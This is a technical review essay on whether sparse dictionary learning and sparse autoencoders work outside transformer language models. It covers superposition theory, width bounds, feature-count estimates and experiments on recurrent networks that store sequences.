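# Do the assumptions of sparse dictionary learning hold outside transformer language models?

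## What sparse dictionary learning assumes about a network

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a dataset as the sum of a few elements from a large learned set. Researchers apply it to a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute between input and output. The learned set is called the dictionary, and each element, called an atom, is a direction (or sometimes a matrix) in the space of activations. Ideally, each atom corresponds to one feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of French text or a curved edge. A researcher could then read a list of several thousand numbers as a short list of properties.

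Whether sparse dictionary learning works depends on the network. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few atoms in a large dictionary. Its current form and most of the evidence for it come from work on transformer language models, which predict text by comparing each token (a word or piece of a word) directly with the tokens before it.

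Language models have since become more varied. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a curated list of documented releases and classes 17 of 27 records from 2026 as hybrids, against 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025. That count includes models that only mix kinds of attention. A stricter count would include only models with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that a layer updates at every token. Five of the eleven leading open-weight models in the paper's September 2026 comparison have one, and all eleven keep some direct lookup of earlier tokens.

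The evidence is thinner outside language. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory and practice, lists eight lines of work beyond language models, from brain-recording transformers to a fluid simulator. None of these concerns a game-playing agent or a robot policy, and the survey's search found no large-scale study of a selective state-space language model. The survey also points out that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the features violate its assumptions. A reconstruction alone therefore does not show that the assumptions hold.

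### The equation and the autoencoder

The underlying model is short:

x ≈ Dz, with at most k nonzero entries in z.

Here x is an activation vector of m numbers. D is a matrix whose p columns are the atoms, normally scaled to length one, and z is the code, which lists how strongly each atom contributes. There are usually many more atoms than dimensions. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 atoms for the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*, which is 8 and 32 times the number of activation dimensions.

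Learning such a model means solving two problems at once, finding the code for each x and finding the dictionary that suits all the data. Classical methods search for the code in many small steps. An SAE computes it in a single step with an encoder, then rebuilds the activation with a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the b terms are learned offsets, and the columns of W_dec are the atoms. In the original version, training minimises

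L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. As a side effect, it pushes all the strengths towards zero, including those of atoms that should be active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and fixing the number of active atoms directly:

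z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖².

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4 better than the ReLU version did at the same number of active atoms, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. The largest SAE had 16 million atoms. When its reconstructions were substituted into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, so the part the SAE missed mattered a good deal to GPT-4's predictions.

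Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active atom per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure, because it would hold a separate atom for each possible activation. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the network's features.

### The assumptions, one at a time

Researchers list different assumptions for sparse dictionary learning. He et al. list decomposability, linearity, sparsity and overcompleteness (more features than dimensions). Chiaburu, Motzkus et al. (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list overcompleteness, sparsity and near-orthogonal atoms. It is useful to consider each assumption separately because a network can satisfy one and violate another.

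Take the number of features. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, the reading of another changes too. (How many features fit before interference becomes too costly is a question for theory, which the next section takes up.)

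Many units (single neurons or convolutional channels) are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. This observation first suggested superposition, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because units can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along perpendicular directions, which are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions.

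The size of a dictionary doesn't prove that a network has superposition, because the researcher chooses it. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million atoms, but only about 12 million ever became active. Superposition may be absent in some networks. Shi and colleagues report a study by Yıldırım of a transformer that forecasts time series. Widening the dictionary changed performance by 0.2% on average, and large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive. The study covers only one site in one model, but it shows what a network without superposition might look like.

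The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network encodes features as directions in activation space, with a feature's strength given by the length along its direction. An activation is then the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each f is its current strength. The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activations to be linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Recognising a dog from pixels, for example, is a nonlinear computation.

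One argument for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions is that each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. This argument does not depend on attention or text. It applies to any network that alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions, which is a reason to expect other architectures to represent features linearly too.

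Even language models have apparent exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and that edits within the plane of the circle changed the models' answers. Prieto and colleagues replied with a construction in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a low-dimensional space also produces a circle, so it remains unclear whether these circles are true exceptions. Under either reading, a dictionary needs several atoms to represent a curve, because each atom is a straight line.

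Sparsity means that only a few features are active on any one input. This is plausible in language, because most sentences cover only a few subjects. It is less obvious for a robot arm, whose joint angles have a value at every moment. A feature that is active on most inputs incurs the L1 penalty each time, so training may leave it out of the dictionary, which adds to the reconstruction error. With TopK, the number of active atoms doesn't measure how sparse the network's features are, because the researcher sets the limit. If k is 32, every input gets at most 32 active atoms, however many features the network uses.

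Near-orthogonality concerns the angles between atoms. The standard measure is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms:

μ(D) = max |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j.

Low coherence means that no two atoms point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. More than the other assumptions, this one comes from the tool, because a one-step encoder is guaranteed to find the right code only when coherence is small. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the practical consequences in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. On images of handwritten digits, they compared four one-step SAEs with a version that picks one atom, subtracts its contribution and then looks for the atom that best fits the remainder.

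The step-by-step version learned a more coherent dictionary, meaning its atoms overlapped more overall, although the atoms it chose for any single image overlapped less. Digits and pen strokes naturally overlap, as do many things that form a hierarchy. So a near-orthogonal dictionary from an ordinary SAE could reflect either the network or an encoder that works badly with overlapping atoms.

Even if all four assumptions hold, an atom may not mean anything to a person. Elhage and colleagues wanted their notion of a feature to include properties that nobody yet understands, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model uses. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of atoms from image models. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with an atom's activation on each patch, and had it guess what the atom responded to. A language model then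 used the guess to predict the atom's activation on other images, and they scored the atom by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The usual structural measures, including sparsity, coherence and reconstruction quality, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a dictionary can do well on all of them and still be unintelligible.

### Three features in a plane

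A small example shows how the assumptions depend on one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes three colours stored in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues work out the symmetrical version, with three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each pair overlaps by cos 120° = −0.5, so the coherence is 0.5, the lowest possible for three directions in a plane.

If feature strengths are never negative, we can read a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU.

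| Strengths of the three features | Stored vector | Dot products | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two dimensions can hold three features as vectors 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, its reading is exact at any strength, because the interference is purely negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active at strength 1, each suppresses the other by half, so both read 0.5. If one of the two is only half as strong as the other, it reads 0. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

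In the rows with two active features, the stored vector still contains the information, and only the one-step readout loses it. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and every point inside a wedge is a positive combination of the two directions that bound it in exactly one way. A decoder that searched for the smallest set of active features would therefore recover the pair 1 and 0.5 exactly. Costa and colleagues identified the same readout failure in one-step SAEs. It matters more when features are often active together, which depends on the data as well as on the architecture.

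### From the visual cortex to language models

Sparse dictionary learning began with images. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether sparsity could explain this. They trained 192 patterns on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes, with only two aims, to rebuild each patch and to use few active patterns. The resulting patterns resembled the cells' preferred edges, whereas those from principal components analysis, which requires perpendicular directions, mostly did not. Their method found each code by running a set of equations until they settled, and it recovered overlapping components from artificial images. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997),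 focused particularly on dictionaries with more patterns than dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues connected this line of work to trained networks in 2022, when they proposed superposition as the reason units in language models are so hard to interpret. If the features are sparse and outnumber the units, sparse coding is a natural way to look for them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did so with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 units in a small transformer was decomposed into more than 4,000 features. An SAE decomposes a network's activations rather than images, as Olshausen and Field did, so the sparsity it finds may come from the world, from the network or from its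 own training objective.

### Where each model family keeps its activations

In a transformer language model, each token has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Most SAEs are trained on this vector, though He and colleagues also trained them on the outputs of individual attention layers and of the feed-forward layers between them. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

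Convolutional image networks slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a channel, a map of its responses at every position, and the channel values at one position form the vector that a dictionary decomposes. The network applies its activation function to each channel separately, which favours features that line up with individual channels. Elhage and colleagues cite the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a clear case. A dictionary's features therefore need to be compared with the channels themselves, which may already be interpretable.

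An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each patch as a token with its own residual stream. Many models add one token that stands for the whole image. Chiaburu and colleagues trained their SAEs on patches, whereas most earlier work on images used whole-image vectors. The two choices may not produce the same atoms.

Protein and genome models process chains of amino acids or DNA letters much as a language model processes text. The protein model ESM2 is a transformer with a residual-stream vector for each amino acid. Some genome models are hybrids that replace most of their attention layers with long convolutions, which combine information across thousands of positions.

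Game-playing agents and robot policies turn observations into actions. They are built from the same parts as the families above. Agents that take a board or screen as input have channel maps, agents with memory have a recurrent state, and many recent robot policies, which start from a pretrained vision-language model, have a residual stream. They differ in their training, which uses rewards or demonstrations instead of text prediction.

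Recurrent language models carry the past in a recurrent state. State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba belong here, as do models with linear attention. A Mamba model also has a residual stream between its layers, so there are two places to look. In the simplest linear attention the state is a matrix S that grows by one product per token,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where k acts as an address and v as the content to store. The layer reads the state by multiplying it with a query vector. Everything shares one matrix of fixed size, so, as Tan and colleagues put it, individual past tokens are no longer directly retrievable. Superposition seems almost unavoidable in such a memory once the text is long enough, but the natural atom there is a matrix, and a standard SAE has only vectors.

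Hybrids mix these layers with attention layers, and the choice of site matters even more in them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models, the recurrent state carries the target of a retrieval and helps build the query, and ordinary attention then performs the lookup. A dictionary for the residual stream covers that target only after a layer has read it out of the state.

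### What the tests can show

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can read the property from the activations. Higher up, a method recovers the feature's direction, or an edit along that direction changes behaviour in the expected way. At the highest level, an explanation in terms of features predicts results beyond those used to build it. The kinds of test in the following sections fall at different levels.

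Researchers can check atoms against the true features only in small networks where they planted those features themselves. These networks can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, but a success may not transfer to other networks, because the researchers also chose how sparse and independent the features would be. For large networks, the closest substitute is a null baseline, which is the score a method gets on a network that has learned nothing, such as the score of an SAE on an untrained network. If the trained network's score is about the same, the score reflects the data or the method and cannot support a claim about what the network learned.

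Comparing atoms with single units shows whether a dictionary adds anything to the network's own coordinates. This comparison is most meaningful for convolutional channels. Measurements of geometry, such as coherence and the share of inputs on which each atom is active, bear directly on linearity and sparsity. They also reflect the inductive biases of the SAE used, so a result is more convincing when it also holds for a different kind of dictionary.

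Protein and genome models offer a check that text lacks, because biologists have annotated many sequences independently of interpretability research. An atom that agrees with those annotations tracks something real in the input, though the network may not use it. The most direct way to test the role of architecture is to match atoms between a transformer and a recurrent model trained on the same text. A close match would suggest that the data shape the features more than the architecture does, unless using the same SAE method on both models produced the match by itself.

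Interventions provide the strongest evidence of what a network uses. A researcher removes or strengthens one atom's contribution and observes whether the output changes as predicted and whether anything else changes. Shi and colleagues point out that even a clean result supports only a causal claim about that direction, and that the same result could equally occur in a network with fewer features than dimensions.

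## What theory says about when networks pack in more features than dimensions

Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends largely on how often features are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models small enough to show this trade-off in full.

### The toy model

The input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The model compresses the list into d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

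h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The model stores and reads each feature along the same direction, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over inputs, with a weight Iᵢ for how much each feature matters:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the model stores depends on how sparse they are. When every feature is always active, the model stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and doesn't store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stores only the two most important features at every sparsity.

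The loss of that linear version helps to explain the difference. Up to constants, it is

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The left-hand sum shrinks as the model stores more features, while the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In the linear version, storing more features than dimensions never shrinks the left-hand sum by more than it increases the right-hand sum. With a ReLU and a single feature active at strength 1, each interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the right-hand sum, as with the three features in a plane, and a negative offset can cancel small positive overlaps. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but such inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

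Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. Each feature is active at strength 1 with probability q, independently of the other. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active, so its expected squared error is 2q². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of q, so sharing the dimension is better whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. But the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how sparse the features are. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect one property) therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

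This model is only a linear map into a smaller space followed by a thresholded readout. It has no attention, sequence or text, so the argument is not specific to transformers. It applies to any layer with a bottleneck and sparse inputs, including the channels of an image network or an agent. It also applies loosely to a recurrent state, although that state may be a matrix.

The toy model's results carry over to real networks only to a limited extent, because its training rewards it for rebuilding every feature, whereas a real layer benefits only from features that its task uses. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes do. Redwood Research, which replicated many of the experiments, found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping a feature looked quite different with other activation functions.

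### What an architecture changes

If the basic argument is general, the amount of superposition in an architecture should depend on a few quantities, most obviously the width of the layer and the number of features the task needs. A network with 500 dimensions and 300 useful features doesn't need superposition. When features are plentiful, doubling the toy model's width doubles the number of features it stores.

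Sparsity sets the number per dimension. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. If each feature is active on a fraction q of inputs, the number of recoverable features is at most of the order of

d / (q ln(1/q)).

Without the unknown constant, this comes to about 4 features per dimension at q = 10%, 22 at 1% and 145 at 0.1%. Language contains many rare features, such as references to a particular minor public figure, while a game with a fixed set of pieces and moves may contain far fewer.

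How a network arranges features also depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set were always active together. The model made the directions within each set nearly perpendicular and let directions from different sets overlap. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions. When there was too little room, features that always occurred together merged into one direction, their average, so no dictionary could separate them.

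The last factor is whether a nonlinearity encourages features to align with single units. The toy model's bottleneck, like a residual stream, has no such nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, every unit served one feature. At 10%, a few units became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic, so even a nonlinearity that favours single units does not prevent superposition.

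This fits an observation about the image classifier InceptionV1, whose later layers have more polysemantic units than its early ones. Later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But units can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation led several features to share a unit even though each could have had its own.

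Elhage and colleagues also predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of units on each input. Such a model can have many more units for the same amount of computation, so its features have less need to share units.

### How much interference a given width allows

For the same number of active features, a wider layer has less interference between them. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, so it averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. If k features are active at strength 1, each adds an error of about that size to the reading of any other feature. Errors with random signs partly cancel, giving a total of about √(k/d). If all the errors had the same sign, the total would be about k/√d.

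| Dimensions d | Typical overlap, 1/√d | Interference from 8 active features, √(8/d) | The same with no cancellation, 8/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.125 |

Suppose a later layer treats a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. At 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, that threshold is almost five standard deviations above an inactive feature's average reading, so an inactive feature would exceed it about once in two million readings. At 32 dimensions, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average. The layer would then treat about 16% of inactive features as active and miss about 14% of active ones.

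Training can choose better directions than random ones, but only up to a point. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n unit vectors, n(n − d)/d. Dividing it by the number of ordered pairs gives a mean squared overlap of

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)),

which approaches 1/d, the value for random vectors, as n grows. At 32 dimensions with eight active features, the best arrangement of 64 features lowers the interference from 0.50 to 0.36. With only 32 features it falls to zero.

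A wide language model can therefore store many thousands of features with little interference if few are active at once. A narrow agent, such as one with 32 channels that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, should store only a few more features than it has channels, or share directions mainly between features that rarely occur together. If it does neither, the interference between its features should be large enough to measure.

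The prediction is sensitive to the assumption that eight features are active. With 192 active features, the interference at 768 dimensions also reaches 0.5. In a convolutional agent, the relevant count is the number of features active at one board position, which may be as low as one or two.

### How many features one readout can recover

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which means a fixed linear readout can recover each feature from the activation. They ask how many dimensions make both possible, to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features.

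At a fixed error, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. A decoder that searches for the sparsest code needs only about k log(n/k). The k² factor comes from the worst case (the last column of the table), in which all k errors have the same sign. Each overlap must then stay below ε/k, and random vectors need a width of order (log n)/μ² to keep their overlaps below μ.

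If the number of features active at once, k, is fixed, the total number of features, n, can grow exponentially with width. But if each feature has a fixed chance of being active, k grows with n, so the earlier limit applies and n grows only in proportion to width.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and an activation function to the readout hardly changes the required width. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU made superposition possible. The theorem covers every combination of k features, while the toy model's advantage is an average over sparse inputs, many of which have just one active feature.

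Networks seldom face the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes the set of active features and draws all the feature directions at random. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This theorem formalizes the √(k/d) estimate, and the required width now grows with k rather than k². For 10,000 features, eight of them active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 930 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for the worst case needs about 11,800. Both widths are sufficient but not necessary. A normal approximation like the one used for the table gives a failure rate of about 1% at 768 dimensions. In Vompa's simulations, with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, this kind of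 approximation became accurate as failures became rare.

Vompa's paper raises one possible difference between architectures. Transformers can in principle carry out the step-by-step decoding that recovers more densely packed features, although they may not do so in practice. If they do, a language model might use features that a one-step SAE cannot read. How much the choice of decoder matters also depends on the data. Feature strengths fell off steeply in language-model activations, which favoured decoders that subtract the strongest feature first. They were flatter in image encoders, where the choice of decoder mattered less.

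Garg and colleagues also weaken the case for expecting near-orthogonal features. A linear readout works if the readout direction for each feature is nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features, even if the storage directions almost coincide. Garg and colleagues show this by starting with nearly perpendicular vectors, then adding one shared vector to every storage direction and a different shared vector to every readout direction. The storage directions can no longer almost coincide if all the vectors must have length close to one. High coherence in a dictionary therefore does not by itself show that a network cannot read its features separately.

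In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) bound how much superposition can help in a version of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They measure the improvement in loss over always predicting zero. Without superposition, or with a linear model, the best improvement is of order qd. With superposition and a cubic activation, it is of order qd³, and the upper and lower bounds match when q is below about 1/d³.

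At ten dimensions, this means a gain of up to a hundredfold, ignoring constant factors, for features active on fewer than one input in a thousand. This very sparse regime shrinks quickly as width grows, and at 768 dimensions it would cover only features active on fewer than one input in 450 million. For more common features, the bounds no longer match, so how much superposition helps there remains open.

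### What the theorems take as given

All these results, including those of Garg and colleagues, assume that features are linear and sparse rather than deriving these properties. Vompa also assumes that feature directions are random and independent of feature strengths, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also assume that features are independent and equally important. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) likewise assumes that each activation can be written as Az, where z is a sparse code and A is a well-behaved matrix.

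The theorems show that superposition would work if a network's features were linear and sparse, so they are not evidence that the features have either property. At most, a theorem could help refute these assumptions if a network reliably read more features from a layer than the bounds allow. Showing this is currently difficult because the bounds on the necessary width hold only up to unspecified constants.

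The width bounds also assume that the decoder knows the feature directions. A network's next layer can learn them during training, but a researcher must estimate them from activations, which is a separate problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* addresses whether the set of directions is unique. It compares a dictionary of features to a vocabulary for describing situations. Informally, under its conditions, any vocabulary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for at least one of them. That would give researchers a reason to prefer one dictionary over another, but only if an exact sparse description exists.

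### Overlap that matters and overlap that does not

The √(k/d) estimate treats all pairs of features alike. In practice, two features with almost the same direction cause no interference if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, account for this with a quantity they call effective interference. For atoms i and j it is

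Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

where ρ is the overlap of the two directions, π is the share of inputs on which both atoms are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

An overlap of 0.9 between atoms that never occur together gives zero. An overlap of 0.1 gives 0.01 whether the atoms occur together on 20% of inputs with an average product of 0.5 or on 1% of inputs with an average product of 10. Frequent weak interference and rare strong interference could affect a network quite differently, so Costa and Tolooshams also report the three factors separately.

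Coherence uses only ρ, so it cannot measure harm. Effective interference doesn't fully measure it either. Its sign shows whether two atoms reinforce each other (positive) or partly cancel (negative) in the reconstruction, but either effect can make the reconstruction better or worse, depending on the activation being rebuilt.

The overlap among atoms that are active together also depends on the SAE that supplies them. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on the language model Pythia-160M. SAEs that used the same unit-length directions for encoding and decoding, with no offset, reduced this overlap. Those with a separate encoder or an offset kept more of the reinforcing overlap. The pattern was similar for images of handwritten digits.

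### Estimating superposition in trained networks

The toy model's feature count comes from its known weights. For networks with unknown features, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed an estimate based on entropy. They train an SAE, add up each atom's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all atoms, which gives each atom a share sᵢ. The number of "effective features" is then

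F = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

and ψ = F/N compares it with the number of units N. Four atoms with equal shares give F = 4. If one atom has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret ψ above 1 as superposition.

They first tested the measure on 100 toy models, each with 20 features and five units. The estimates from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the toy models' own weights. They then applied it to several kinds of network:

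| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Small transformers that reverse or sort sequences | 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, with ψ never above 1 |
| Small network learning modular addition | Sharp drop in F when it began to generalise |
| Pythia-70M, a language model | Highest F in an early feed-forward layer |
| Fully connected and convolutional image networks, including ResNet-18 | F rose or fell under adversarial training, depending on the task and the width |

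The reversal and sorting results are the clearest sign that the task matters. When Bereska and colleagues gave these transformers fewer dimensions, performance collapsed and ψ did not rise above 1. They suggest that such tasks need most of their features on every input, so they lack the sparsity that lets features share dimensions with little interference. If so, transformers have no special tendency towards superposition, and whether they use it depends on the task.

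Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs (small changes designed to cause errors) as superposition formed, and predicted that training against such inputs would reduce superposition. In the image networks, this training reduced F by up to 60% on ten-class problems but as much as doubled it on two-class problems. Among single-layer networks, it reduced the number of features in narrow networks and increased it in wide ones. The effect of width relative to the demands of the task fits the theory and appeared in both convolutional and fully connected networks, but the predicted general reduction in superposition did not occur.

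The absolute numbers are less reliable. For the early layer of Pythia-70M, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000, or 20 per unit, in another. The measure also gives little weight to rare features, which superposition can store most easily. In the paper's example, 1,000 interpretable features might count as only 50 effective ones. The count can also be inflated. An SAE with a weak sparsity penalty kept splitting features as its dictionary grew, which raised F although the network had not changed.

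Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not to count features. Such comparisons are harder across architectures than within one. If a language model and a 32-channel agent get dictionaries of the same size, the agent's is far larger relative to its width. If dictionary size is scaled to width instead, the upper limit on F differs between the two networks even before the SAEs are trained.

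## Small networks whose features are known in advance

The theorems in the previous section assume that features are linear. A small network with a simple task allows a direct test of this assumption, because the task determines what the network must represent. For example, a network that repeats sequences correctly must have stored each token and its position, so the only open question is how it stored them.

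### Repeating a sequence

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, on this task. The network reads up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a start marker, and must output the same tokens in order. As it does so, it receives each token it has just produced as its next input. Everything it remembers about the sequence passes through its recurrent state h, a vector of 48 to 1,024 numbers with the update rule

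hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

Here u is the new content, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate z (between 0 and 1) sets how much of each unit the network overwrites.

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for the token at that position. To test this, they looked for a rotation of the state that put each position in separate coordinates. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's and let the unchanged network decode the result. If the hypothesis held, the output would contain the copied tokens at those positions and the original tokens elsewhere. This worked well at sizes 512 and 1,024 but almost never at 128 or below.

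The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The network receives its own last output as input, so it could look up the pair that starts with that token and produce the second member. Pairs alone would not be enough for sequences in which a token recurs. Swapping pairs worked at size 256 and about half the time at 128, but still failed at 48 and 64.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In the largest network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, which reserves some units for each position. At size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation, in which a token's identity sets the direction and its position sets the magnitude. They tested it by replacing the token at position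 j with another:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b.

Each e is a learned vector for a token, and s(j) is a learned scale that depends only on position. Csordás and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the whole output sequence was correct.

| Size of state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats unseen sequences correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
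| Swap of single-token subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap of token-pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time.

The paper's introduction describes the networks from size 128 up as having position-specific linear subspaces. For single tokens, the table supports this only from size 512 up. At 128, a linear probe for the whole sequence was right 31% of the time, so the network of that size falls somewhere in between.

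The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a code is nonlinear. The case that networks of sizes 48 and 64 use a nonlinear code also depends on the other tests failing. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a small nonlinear network 4%, while a probe built to peel off one token at a time recovered 97%.

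### Why no single direction isolates a token

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version with exact scales, in which the first token enters at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on. Suppose a direction v is meant to detect token a in third place. Its response is 0.16 (v · a) when a is third, but v · a when a is first, which is more than six times as large. Any direction that detects a token in third place therefore responds much more strongly to the same token earlier in the sequence.

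With two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and three positions, we can list every state. The sequence aba, for instance, gives (1 + 0.16, 0.4) = (1.16, 0.4). The two coordinates always add up to 1.56, so all eight states lie on one line, and the first coordinate is enough to tell them apart:

| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

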